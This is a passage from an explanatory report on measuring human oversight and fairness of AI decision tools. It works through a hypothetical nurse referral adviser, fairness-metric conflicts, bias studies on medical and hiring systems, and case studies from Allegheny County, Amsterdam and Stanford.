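An AI tool that is usually right can reduce total errors even when its users miss most of its mistakes. Suppose nurses working alone make the wrong referral decision in 200 of 1,000 cases, and this 20% error rate is the same in the cases the tool gets right and the cases it gets wrong. The tool is wrong in 100 cases. Its correct advice halves the nurses' error rate to 10%, which leaves 90 errors in the other 900 cases. When its advice is wrong, the nurses follow it 70% of the time, which adds 70 errors. The total is 160 errors, a fifth fewer than the nurses made alone.

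Now suppose the adviser gets worse and is wrong in 300 cases, while the nurses treat its advice as before. They make 70 errors in the 700 cases with correct advice and 210 in the 300 cases with wrong advice.

| Errors in 1,000 cases | Adviser wrong in 100 | Adviser wrong in 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses alone | 200 | 200 |
| Nurses who always obey the adviser | 100 | 300 |
| Nurses who review its advice | 160 | 280 |

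With these rates, the adviser reduces errors only when it is wrong in fewer than one case in six. The heart-sound experiment showed a similar pattern. When its system was 90% reliable, participants did worse than the system alone. After the system deteriorated, they did better than it did but worse than people without it. Schlicker and colleagues propose that oversight counts as successful if people with AI outperform the AI alone, or at least do no worse than people without it. An institution needs to choose between these standards, because the nurses in the example meet only one at a time.

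The ministry would need to know how serious the errors on each side are before it took the middle row as a reason to remove the nurse while the adviser is good. The table counts all errors equally, and the nurse's 30 correct rejections may include the child with no way to reach the regional hospital.

### Why agreement is a poor measure of review

Many institutions can easily count how often staff agree with a system. In the example, the nurses agree with the adviser in 880 cases when it is good (810 correct decisions and 70 wrong ones) and in 840 after it deteriorates (630 correct and 210 wrong). Agreement falls only from 88% to 84%, while errors rise by three-quarters.

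A high rate of agreement can mean that the advice is good or that nobody is checking it. An agency's record of how often its staff overrode a system has the same weakness. The nurses override the good adviser 120 times, and a manager who saw only that number might praise them for their independence, even though 90 of those overrides are wrong.

Penda used a measure of this kind to encourage clinicians to use its tool. The "left in red" rate is the share of visits in which the tool's final signal was still red, usually because the clinician had not resolved the problem it raised. Managers told each clinician their rate and how it compared with their colleagues'. This made some sense, because Penda had reviewed the red alerts, found them generally sound, and wanted to know why clinicians ignored them. But rejecting a mistaken alert also raises a clinician's rate. If the alerts became less accurate,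 the clinicians who gave in to them most often would have the best scores.

### What to measure instead

The ministry needs at least two rates: how often nurses accept correct advice and how often they reject incorrect advice. In the example, these are 90% and 30%. Neither is enough alone, since a nurse who rejected everything would catch every error. To calculate them, someone other than the nurse and the adviser must establish which advice was correct.

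In the later Kenyan trial, an expert panel did this with real cases. The experts reviewed 1,000 outputs with red alerts and judged separately whether the advice was safe and appropriate, whether the clinician had followed it, and whether the clinician's choice was justified. They considered 918 outputs wholly or mostly safe and appropriate, but 716 of the clinicians' choices unjustified. At most 82 of those choices concerned the other outputs, so at least 634 concerned good advice. The main problem with these alerts was therefore clinicians not acting fully on good advice. The panel considered only 42 outputs unsafe or inappropriate, too few to measure precisely how well clinicians catch bad advice.

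Planted errors can supply the missing cases. Researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine argue that the EU's AI Act should require tests of human oversight, because oversight often fails, though it sometimes works, as when British child welfare workers corrected an algorithm's wrong advice. The ministry can plant errors in old cases, since it can't give nurses wrong advice about real patients. If 20 nurses each review 40 cases, four of them with wrong advice, the ministry gets 80 reviews of planted errors. That is enough to estimate a detection rate of 30% to within about ten percentage points, or somewhat less precisely if the nurses differ a lot. Errors should be rare in the test, because nurses who see one in every second case will soon become more suspicious than they are at work. The set should include errors in both directions and some that only local knowledge would reveal.

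Recording the nurse's decision before and after the advice is useful even if it doesn't improve the decision, because the ministry can then count how often advice turned a wrong decision into a right one and how often it did the reverse. In live use, the ministry could also borrow Penda's "shadow mode", in which the tool recorded what it would have advised clinicians without access to AI Consult but didn't show it to them. Unlike the audit's count of 67, a comparison of clinicians with and without access in cases where the advice was wrong would show how many of the errors came from the advice and how many the clinicians would have made anyway.

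Nurses can't be expected to notice a gradual decline in the adviser's accuracy. A nurse who consults it 20 times a month would get wrong advice about twice if its error rate were 10% and about six times if it were 30%, and might never learn of most of these errors. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers are better placed to watch for such changes. The ministry could have a panel check a random sample of the adviser's advice from all the clinics each month and warn nurses when the error rate rises.

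## What does fairness testing measure, and what does it leave to judgement?

The ministry can use its monthly sample to estimate how often the adviser is wrong overall, but that figure would not show whether most of the wrong advice went to one part of the population. The ministry needs a fairness metric to check for this, a number that compares a system's results or errors between groups of people.

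Clinicians can't do this check from their own experience. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a sepsis alarm that hundreds of American hospitals adopted before anyone had evaluated it independently. In 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians, who saw the alerts one patient at a time, had not noticed. Spotting a difference between groups would be even harder, because each clinician would have to keep a separate tally for each group.

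### Three ways to compare groups

Suppose the ministry compares patients from remote villages with patients who live near a clinic. Remote families make the journey only when somebody is very ill, so 500 of 1,000 remote patients need referral to hospital, compared with 200 of 1,000 nearby patients. These shares are the groups' base rates. In both groups, the adviser flags 80% of the patients who need referral, and 80% of its flags are right.

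| | Remote villages | Near a clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Need referral | 500 | 200 |
| Flagged and need referral | 400 | 160 |
| Flagged but do not need it | 100 | 40 |
| Share of all patients flagged | 50% | 20% |
| Missed, among those who need referral | 20% | 20% |
| False alarms, among those who do not | 20% | 5% |
| Share of flags that are right | 80% | 80% |

Equal selection rates, also called demographic or statistical parity, would require the adviser to flag the same share of each group. The adviser falls far short, flagging nearby patients at only 40% of the rate for remote patients. It would also fail the looser rule that American regulators apply to hiring, under which each group's acceptance rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's (Kusner and Loftus, 2020, reprinted in Stoyanovich and Wood's course reader, *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*). But an adviser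 that never made a mistake would have the same 40% ratio. If the ministry forced both rates to 35%, the adviser would have to miss at least 150 remote patients who needed hospital and send at least 150 nearby patients who didn't. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, considers equal selection rates well suited to jobs and university admissions but hard to justify for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, and they are equally hard to justify for referrals.

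Equal error rates require that, among people with the same true need, mistakes are equally common in both groups. *Auditing fairness in clinical AI systems using provenance-based simulation* defines *equal opportunity* as covering only people who have the need. The adviser satisfies it because it finds 80% of them in each group. *Equalised odds* also covers people who don't have the need. The adviser fails it because a remote patient who could safely stay at home is four times as likely to be sent to hospital as one in the other group.

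Equal predictive value, or predictive parity, requires a flag to be right equally often in each group. The adviser passes this test. Its supplier could therefore correctly advertise that a flag means the same thing wherever the patient lives, while an association of remote villages could also correctly complain about four times the rate of needless journeys.

### Why the metrics conflict

Better engineering might reduce both groups' errors, but it can't generally make all these rates equal. Chouldechova shows why with an identity that links them. Write p for the base rate and V for the share of flags that are right. Then

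false alarm rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − V) / V × (1 − miss rate)

The identity follows from counting patients. Correct flags make up p × (1 − miss rate) of all patients, and there are (1 − V) / V false flags for every correct one. Dividing the share of all patients who are falsely flagged by the share who don't need referral, 1 − p, gives the false alarm rate. This is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 20%, for remote patients and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 5%, for nearby patients. Only the first factor, p / (1 − p), differs, and it depends on the share of patients who need referral, which the adviser doesn't control.

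The ministry could require a false alarm rate of 20% in both groups. If the adviser still found 80% of those in need, it would send 160 nearby patients, instead of 40, on needless journeys, and only half of its flags for nearby patients would be right. Nurses who noticed this would have good reason to take those flags less seriously.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for systems that give a probability instead of a yes or no. Their first requirement is calibration, which means, for example, that about 30% of the people given a 30% risk in each group should have the condition. The second is that people who have the condition should get the same average score in both groups, and the third is that people who don't have it should too. A system can meet all three requirements only if it predicts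 perfectly or the groups have equal base rates, and it can come close only if one of those cases nearly holds. Meeting all three doesn't guarantee that a system is useful, because when base rates are equal, a system can do so by giving every patient that rate as their score.

The proof doesn't depend on how the scores are produced, and Kleinberg and colleagues point out that it applies equally to human decision-makers. The ministry would face the same conflict if it replaced the adviser with its best doctors.

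The best-known dispute of this kind concerned COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as comparable white defendants to have been rated high risk. The tool's developer replied that a high-risk rating was right about equally often for both groups. Chouldechova confirmed both findings in data on 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, where 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white defendants reoffended within two years. Because those rates differed, a tool whose high-risk ratings were right equally often for both groups could not also have equal error rates. This result does not settle whether courts should have used the tool, and Chouldechova stresses that fairness is a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one.

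### Which groups and which errors

Before the ministry can calculate any of these metrics, it has to choose which groups to compare. Suppose half of the 500 remote patients who need referral are female, and the adviser flags 225 of the 250 males (90%) but only 175 of the 250 females (70%). It still flags 80% of the remote patients who need referral, the same as for nearby patients, so comparing only remote and nearby patients would miss the gap between the sexes. The ministry could test every combination of sex, age, language and district, but many of the groups would be too small for a reliable estimate, so someone who knows why particular patients get worse care has to choose which groups to test first.

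The ministry also has to decide which errors matter most. Chouldechova cites estimates that, in criminal justice, failing to identify a future offender costs from 2.6 to more than 15 times as much as wrongly labelling someone high risk. This wide range suggests that the estimate depends heavily on who makes it. The effect of a wrong label also depends on how the score is used. A high-risk label is a burden if it lengthens a sentence, but American federal courts also have a tool meant to direct support to people at high risk, so being wrongly labelled may bring a benefit.

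A needless referral takes a day of a family's time and the money for the fare, and remote families pay more for each journey. A missed referral may lead to a death. The adviser misses the same share of patients in need in both groups, but that share amounts to 100 remote patients and 40 nearby ones. A health minister might reasonably accept more needless referrals in remote villages in order to miss fewer patients there, which a requirement of equal error rates would forbid. The metrics cannot settle whether the minister is right, because they don't specify how many needless journeys are worth accepting to avoid one missed referral.

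### When the label itself is unfair

The table depends on knowing who needed referral. In practice, the ministry would use a proxy for need, which developers call a label, and the label can be wrong more often for one group than another. Suppose it counted patients as needing referral if they were later admitted to hospital. All 200 nearby patients in need were admitted, but only 300 of the 500 remote ones were, because the rest couldn't travel. If the adviser had flagged 240 of those 300, only 48% of its 500 flags for remote patients would appear correct, against 80% for nearby patients. The ministry might then adjust the adviser to refer fewer remote patients, which would make their care worse.

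*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a very similar case in the United States, where commercial software chose patients for a programme of extra care, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. The study used the software's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients of one academic hospital, together with their later costs and health records. The software did not use race. It predicted each patient's medical costs in the coming year, on the assumption that expensive patients were the ones who needed help.

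The algorithm was fair when judged on costs but not when judged on illness. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost an average of $35,541 and white patients $34,059. But at the score that brought automatic selection for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of conditions because they received less care, so an accurate forecast of cost understated their need.

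The researchers simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the threshold. This raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. They also trained three new models on the same data, each to predict a different outcome, and all three worked reasonably well, even on outcomes they were not trained to predict. But Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost and 26.7% when it predicted chronic conditions that flared up. A developer comparing the models on accuracy would have had little reason to prefer one, but the choice could nearly double the number of Black patients who would get help.

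Doctors could have corrected the software's bias, since they reviewed patients with moderately high scores and could enrol them. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with the same scores would have given 18.3%, and the difference was not statistically significant in the paper's test. Choosing those with the most predicted illness would have given 26.9%. The doctors had the patients' records but corrected little of the bias, perhaps because they were deciding about individuals and never saw the two groups side by side.

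Once the bias had been found, the researchers reduced it by 84% by retraining the software to predict a combination of health and cost, according to HealthExec, a trade publication. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* later tested a method for detecting unfair labels early. The method could identify which of three labels led to the least bias using data on 1,024 patients, about 3% of those available. But somebody first had to propose the three labels, and the argument that illness matters more than cost came from considering the programme's purpose.

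### Changing only a person's race or sex

In a swap test, the tester writes two versions of one case that differ only in the person's stated race, sex or other characteristic, then compares the outputs. Any consistent difference must come from that characteristic. The test needs neither a label nor equal base rates. Economists have long tested employers this way by sending out matching CVs under different names.

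A clean result doesn't prove that the adviser is fair. Kusner and Loftus note that matching outputs can rule out a name as the source of bias, but that few aspects of something as complex as ethnicity are as easy to change as a name. The adviser might make no use of a patient's stated ethnicity and still give worse advice to everyone from a district where one ethnic group lives.

In *Disparity Laundering*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) applied the test to teams of AI models, which some developers use in the hope that discussion will correct individual mistakes. They took 120 real emergency cases and changed only the patient's stated race. Each team consisted of five copies of one model. The copies first judged the case independently, then discussed it for two rounds, and a final step combined their answers. The researchers tested 20 teams, combining each of five models, all of which they ran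 themselves, with each of four arrangements for which copies could read one another's answers.

Working alone, the models gave the Black and white versions different urgency levels in 6% to 11% of comparisons. When they did, they usually rated the Black version as more urgent, by between about 2 to 1 and 9 to 1. All 20 teams kept this tendency in their final decisions. The average gap on the five-level urgency scale was between 0.02 and 0.07 of a level.

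The figures support a more modest conclusion than the title, which suggests that teams hide or magnify the bias of their members. The gap was at least as large after discussion in 13 teams and smaller in seven. Discussion didn't reduce the average gap across all 20 teams, which was 0.044 of a level both before and after, as if one patient in 23 had moved up a level. In one case that illustrates why, three of the five copies rated the Black version one level more urgent than the white version, while the other two gave both versions the same level. During the discussion, those two switched to the majority's ratings.

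These systems would have passed a standard check, because their accuracy against the hospital's recorded urgency levels was about the same for both versions. Reading individual outputs would not have revealed the difference either. In a further run, the models wrote out their reasons, and none of the 1,983 explanations behind the differing decisions mentioned race. A doctor on the ministry's panel who read one of them would have found a sensible account of a plausible decision. The difference appears only when the two versions are compared, so human evaluators need to see pairs just as software does.

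Wang and colleagues then tried to remove the gap. Neither adding an instruction to be fair at the final step nor deleting every mention of race there changed it much, because the copies' earlier urgency ratings already reflected race. Asking each copy to correct its own bias widened the gap in 17 of the 20 teams. The researchers recommend a team in which each copy sees the patient with a different stated race. This reduced the difference between the copies by 67% to 94% when all of them could read one another's answers, but when each could read only the previous one's answer, the difference grew in three of the five models. They also report a simpler solution, which is to withhold the patient's race from the models. The gap is then zero by construction, and accuracy hardly changes. A hospital should probably try that first, though it won't help where other details, such as an address, reveal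 the patient's race.

### What a difference in treatment means

Wang and colleagues argue that software does harm when it treats Black patients as more urgent, even though it isn't obvious that those patients are worse off. Their reasons are that it draws limited emergency staff towards one group, exposes some patients to needless tests and makes care depend on who the patient is. The last reason is persuasive when two patients have the same symptoms.

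However, a gap doesn't show which version got the right treatment. The models tended to rate cases as less urgent than the hospital had. In four of the five models, the ratings for the Black version were therefore slightly closer to the hospital's. A developer could close the gap by rating the white version as more urgent or the Black version as less urgent. Either change would produce a perfect score on the swap test, but the second would make more patients wait longer. Choosing between them requires a clinical opinion about how soon these patients should be seen.

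In other cases, the two versions should get different answers. If a tester changes the home of the two-year-old in the referral adviser example from a remote village to a house beside the regional hospital, the recommended destination should change. If the tester changes the mother's first language, the destination should stay the same, but it would be sensible to offer an interpreter. Counting differences would not separate the appropriate ones from the inappropriate ones.

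Pfohl, Cole-Lewis and colleagues (2024), in *A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases*, asked raters to decide first whether the ideal answers to two questions would differ, and then whether the actual answers showed bias. When raters thought the ideal answers were the same, they reported more bias in pairs whose actual answers differed. When they thought the ideal answers should differ, there was no clear relationship between differences in the actual answers and reported bias. Specialists in health equity, who study avoidable differences in health between groups, were more likely than physicians to say that the ideal answers should differ. Qualified people can therefore disagree about the starting point of a swap test, which is whether the two answers should be the same.

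### When people look for bias in text

The same project produced one of the largest studies of how people judge bias in medical answers. Its collection of questions, EquityMedQA, contains 4,619 examples written to provoke biased answers, for instance by assuming something false about a group. The researchers at Google and elsewhere collected 17,099 ratings, mostly of answers from Med-PaLM 2, the successor to Med-PaLM and now long out of date itself. Besides an overall verdict, raters considered six forms of bias:

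- information that is wrong for some groups
- leaving out some groups' experiences
- stereotypes
- ignoring causes outside a person's control, such as poor access to care
- failing to correct a prejudiced question
- giving some groups less help or information

The physicians and the equity specialists agreed on how common bias was in some sets of questions but not in others.

| What they rated | Physicians reporting bias | Equity specialists reporting bias |
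|---|---|---|
| Answers to EquityMedQA questions | 14.1% | 12.6% |
| Answers to 140 general medical and 100 provocative questions | 7.8% | 22.0% |
| Pairs of answers to hand-written question pairs | 12.7% | 18.3% |

The totals in the first row are similar, but the two groups noticed different things. On questions about health disparities in the United States, the equity specialists more often reported that an answer was wrong for some groups of people or left them out. Physicians reported more bias than the specialists did in answers to ordinary health questions people search for online. Pfohl and colleagues suggest that physicians may look first for biological explanations and equity specialists for social and historical ones, but they didn't test this.

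Members of the public rated only the mixed set in the second row and reported bias more often than either group of professionals. Younger people reported more than older people, especially stereotypes, missing experiences and neglect of causes outside a person's control. Black participants reported more than white participants, while men and women did not differ significantly. The public may have noticed things that the professionals overlooked. They may also have reported bias as a precaution when they couldn't judge the medicine. The study can't distinguish between these explanations because it had no agreed list of which answers were biased. Agreement within each group was also low by Krippendorff's alpha, so counting an answer as biased if any rater objects gives a much higher rate than requiring a majority.

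Both physicians and equity specialists missed bias that other researchers had already documented. Pfohl and colleagues included nine questions from an earlier study of false beliefs about race in medicine. One of Med-PaLM 2's answers repeated the myth that Black and white patients differ in skin thickness, and only one of five physicians and one of five equity specialists marked it as biased. Most raters also accepted answers that recommended an outdated kidney function formula that adjusts for race. A fixed criterion naming that formula would have flagged every answer that recommended it.

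Later researchers have tried running such tests without human raters, but AI judges also have difficulty detecting bias. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs*, generated questions from invented mental health patients, varying their race, gender and style of writing, and had three small AI models classify the 29,256 answers. The judges agreed little better than chance, with an average kappa of 0.118. On one set of answers, one judge's classifications showed that vaguely written questions led to more advice to see a doctor than detailed ones, while another's showed the opposite, and both results were statistically significant. A researcher who used only one judge would have published a firm conclusion about bias that depended on the choice of judge.

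### Why a fair model need not give fair decisions

All these tests examine a system's outputs, but people then act on those outputs. Hiring provides the clearest evidence of how much their decisions can change the result. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) describes an experiment in which an AI system produced shortlists with equal numbers of men and women. The people choosing from them still showed gender bias in some professions, where they had strong preferences. In the European Commission's experiment, professionals advised by the system that ignored nationality still favoured Germans.

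The opposite can also happen. Kaya and Bogers studied Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where recruiters search a database of CVs for people to contact about a vacancy. Since 2023, the site has also shown recruiters a list of AI-recommended candidates, which they can ignore. The researchers compared the share of women's CVs chosen with the share of men's across 58,765 vacancies over 27 months, using a ratio in which 1 means equal selection rates.

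| Who chose the candidates | Women's selection rate divided by men's |
|---|---|
| AI's top recommendations | 0.699 |
| Recruiters who skipped the recommendations | 0.813 |
| Recruiters who looked at the recommendations and then searched | 0.854 |

Kaya and Bogers conclude that humans and AI together are fairer than either alone. There is good evidence that recruiters improved on the AI. On the vacancies where recruiters looked at its recommendations, the AI's top choices had a ratio of 0.710 and the people the recruiters contacted had a ratio of 0.854. Both ratios come from the same vacancies, so differences between vacancies can't explain the gap. The evidence that the AI improved on recruiters working alone is weaker, because recruiters chose when to look at the recommendations, partly based on the vacancy's industry and difficulty. The vacancies where they looked may therefore have attracted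 a different mix of men and women from those where they didn't.

The ratio compares the people contacted with everyone in the database, qualified or not, so a month with many vacancies for electricians would lower it even if recruiters treated every electrician equally. The mix of vacancies can't fully explain the difference, because men were overrepresented in 85% of job categories when the researchers compared candidates only with others in the same category. The rates were unequal even though Jobindex hides names, photos and gender in its search results. Whether the remaining difference is unfair depends on the candidates' qualifications and preferences, which the ratio leaves out.

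Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci (2024), in *Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?*, could draw firmer conclusions because they assigned people at random. They advertised a real web developer job and had technology professionals assess the applications. Assessors who could see applicants' names scored women substantially lower than men. The scores were equal when the names were hidden, and also when assessors saw the names together with a score from an AI recruitment tool. This doesn't prove that the AI's scores were fair, since assessors would probably have followed biased scores to some extent too. The researchers calculate that only a tool substantially biased against women would have left fewer of them among the top applicants than there were without it.

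The AI also changed who applied. In a separate part of the study, the researchers told some job-seekers that AI would assess them and others that people would. The gap between men's and women's completion rates was 36% smaller with AI, because more women and fewer men finished the application. A fairness test on the submitted applications would miss this effect because people who never applied are not in the data.

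The ministry should therefore compare groups at each stage, including what happens after the nurse has read the advice. The adviser correctly flags 80% of the patients who need hospital in both groups. If half of those flagged in the remote group make the journey, against 90% in the nearby group, then 40% of the remote patients who need hospital will get there because of a flag, compared with 72% of the nearby patients. A night bus might narrow that gap, whereas adjusting the adviser's threshold would do little.

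## What happened where institutions combined measurement with judgement?

The referral adviser and its ministry are invented, so they can't show whether combining measurement with judgement works in practice. Four real institutions have published partial evidence: a child welfare agency in Pennsylvania, the city of Amsterdam, Stanford's hospitals and a Wisconsin county's courts. The three government bodies used statistical scores, not language models. Scores make it easy to count how often people departed from the advice, but it isn't always easy to tell whether they were right to do so.

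### Child protection in Allegheny County

When someone calls the child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a call worker decides whether the agency should investigate the family. An investigation may protect a child, but it can also intrude on a family that has done nothing wrong. In August 2016 the county gave its workers the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. According to *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021), researchers did an ethical analysis before the launch, and an independent team evaluated the tool's effects afterwards.

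The tool draws on county records about welfare, criminal justice and behavioural health. For each child in a call, one model estimates the chance that the authorities will remove the child from home, and another estimates the chance of a further call to the hotline. The tool converts these estimates to scores from 1 to 20 and shows the worker the highest. If any child's removal score is 18 or more, the tool labels the investigation "mandatory", although the worker can still close the call with a supervisor's approval.

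Some time after the launch, the county discovered that database queries had been wrongly returning zeros, so workers had seen incorrect scores. Most were close to the correct ones, but some were far off. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used the fault as a natural experiment. They recalculated the scores the tool should have shown and compared them with workers' decisions. Their data covered 11,802 calls between January 2015 and December 2017 in which the worker had a real choice.

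Workers investigated 66% of the calls that the tool displayed as mandatory, but only 57% of those labelled mandatory by mistake. They also compensated for many scores that were too low. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and around 30% of the others. After investigators visited, the agency offered services to more than half of the families whose scores had been too low and 15% of the others. Workers compensated less for scores that were too high, and outside the top range the researchers found no similarly clear correction of these.

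These workers did much better than most participants in experiments with planted errors. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons. The workers could still read the original records, which were correct, and they had learned to do the job before the tool existed. The tool also gave no explanation that might have persuaded them to stop looking.

The workers may not have detected errors. Someone who gives the displayed score little weight and reads the records tends to end up near the correct score, because that score comes from the same records. The workers did take some notice of the tool, since after its launch they investigated 71% of the calls that deserved the mandatory label, up from 58% of equivalent calls before. But the paper implies that they never recognised the underlying fault, which fits the heart-sound experiment, where few doctors noticed that the system had deteriorated.

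### The dispute over race in Allegheny County

In 2022 Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues reported that workers had also reduced racial disparities in the tool's recommendations. The county told them it used different data for its own analysis and sent them a new dataset. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated the calculations in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*.

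| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Tool alone, investigating every high score | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |
| Tool alone, investigating only "mandatory" cases | 32.5% | 20.8% | 11.7 points |

Stapleton and colleagues compared the second row with the third and concluded that workers had reduced the tool's disparity by 10.8 points. But the rule in the third row would have required investigating 58% of the children, and the agency, which investigated about 45%, was probably already handling as many cases as it could. The last row, derived from the paper's counts of children with the mandatory label, shows a smaller gap. Under either rule, the tool alone would have treated the two groups more unequally than the workers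 did, but how much the workers reduced the disparity depends on the rule.

The first two rows show that the gap hardly changed when the tool was introduced, so it is more accurate to say that workers kept the tool from widening the gap than that they closed it.

It is harder to establish whether they were right to do so. The tool alone appeared more accurate than workers using it in the original data (51.0% against 46.5%) but slightly less accurate in the new data (48.4% against 50.4%), and the researchers no longer concluded that either was clearly better. Accuracy here also means only how well each predicted removal from home, the outcome the tool was built to predict. Removal is partly the agency's own decision, and workers told the researchers that they were not trying to predict the same things as the tool. Nobody visits the families whose calls a worker closes, so abuse in those homes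 may never be discovered.

A score can also correct workers' judgement. In *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment at another child protection agency, giving workers access to a score reduced the excess investigations of Black children among children with low scores. The researchers suggest that the score may have replaced stereotypes that workers relied on when they had nothing else to compare a family with. An agency therefore can't assume that its staff will be fairer than the score. The Allegheny figures end in 2018, when the county was using the first version of its tool, so they don't show how workers and the tool perform together in 2026.

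### Welfare checks in Amsterdam

In Amsterdam, a caseworker reads each application for welfare benefits and can pass it to an investigator, who may demand bank records or visit the applicant's home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to figures a city official gave reporters for the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model that would take over the caseworker's first screening. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of the applications it investigated.

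Smart Check used 15 facts about an applicant, such as assets and previous benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. Its developers chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect. They trained it on about 3,400 past investigations, so it could learn any prejudice in them. Another problem was that more than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of applicants. The city also admitted that its staff had applied the label subjectively, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

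The city consulted its data protection officer, a privacy commission and the consultancy Deloitte, and all three approved the plan. The Participation Council, a 15-member body that included welfare recipients and their advocates, first heard about it in autumn 2021. The council's comments led the city to use fewer variables and to drop age, but in March 2022 the council called for an end to the experiment. It argued that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

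The city ran its first bias test two months later. It had decided to compare the number of people wrongly flagged in each group with that group's total size, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

| First version of Smart Check | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged for investigation | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
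| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

By the city's measure, shown in the second row, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged. The measure in the third row may matter more to an honest applicant, and by that measure the difference was about 70%. The difference is reversed in the last row, because flags on Dutch applicants were more often wrong. The model was also biased against men. The city also tested its caseworkers, which few institutions do, and found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

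The developers then changed how much weight each training case carried. For applicants with non-Western nationalities, they gave less weight to cases where the applicant had made serious errors and more weight to cases where the applicant had not. They did the reverse for Western nationalities. This nearly removed the difference by nationality on the city's chosen measure, but Lighthouse Reports found that it widened the gap in how often flags were wrong and the gap between parents and other applicants. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned that a correction for migrants in general could leave migrant women worse off.

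### The pilot and the decision to stop

In spring and summer 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the corrected model. It flagged more people than intended and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. The bias had also reversed. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than others, and women 22% more often than men.

Lighthouse Reports attributes some of the excess flags to a threshold that was too low, which the city could have raised. The reversal is harder to explain, though chance may have contributed to the difference between the sexes. If the pilot had covered 800 men and 800 women and wrongly flagged 120 of the men, a 22% higher rate for women would mean about 146 wrongly flagged. Samples of this size would fairly often differ by that much even if the model treated both sexes alike. The city also lost the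 caseworkers' screening as a comparison, because the model replaced it during the pilot, according to Lighthouse Reports. The Pulitzer Center, however, describes a person reviewing each application at the same time.

Some of the project's staff wanted about another year to improve the model, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the project in November 2023. He later told the city council that a model with "enormous bias" would have been very difficult to justify. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

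Stopping the pilot was reasonable, because the model had failed both tests the city had set. But the model's bias had at least been measured and could be adjusted, while stopping the pilot returned applicants to a process that the city's own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. The city has repeatedly postponed a promised report on bias among its staff.

The case also shows how little influence the people affected had on the main question. Their objection changed the model's inputs, but the project continued for another 20 months until the figures no longer supported it. Amsterdam City Council (2024) abolished the Participation Council in January 2024, citing an evaluation which found that the system wasn't working properly. The decision doesn't give Smart Check as a reason. *Researchworthiness*, the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register entry on Smart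 Check, lists the model as out of use but still describes it as better than staff at choosing whom to investigate, a claim made before the pilot.

### Reviewing hospital tools at Stanford

Stanford Health Care uses FURM (fair, useful and reliable models) assessments to decide whether to adopt AI tools. *Standing on FURM ground* (Callahan, McElfresh and colleagues, 2024) describes three stages. Reviewers first ask whether a tool is worth having, then how the hospital would install it, and finally how to measure its effects once staff are using it.

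The first stage includes a simulation of usefulness, which covers what happens after the model gives its answer. One tool identifies patients who may have peripheral arterial disease, a narrowing of the arteries that supply the limbs, so that doctors can refer them to a specialist clinic. If the tool correctly found 50 such patients a month but the clinic had room for ten, a more accurate model would lengthen the waiting list, whereas another doctor at the clinic would let more patients benefit. The simulation accounts for the model's accuracy, limits such as clinic capacity, and how good or bad each possible outcome would be. Analysts also estimate what the tool would cost to run.

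An earlier audit at Stanford shows why such limits matter. *Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models* compared two models that identify patients who may be near the end of life, so that clinicians can discuss their wishes with them. Among hospitalised cancer patients, Stanford's own model identified 89% of the patients it was meant to find, compared with 27% for a model from the software company Epic. But Stanford's model flagged 75% of all the patients in this group, while Epic's flagged 21%. If clinicians have time to talk to only a fifth of their patients, a model that flags three-quarters of them gives little help in deciding whom to talk to.

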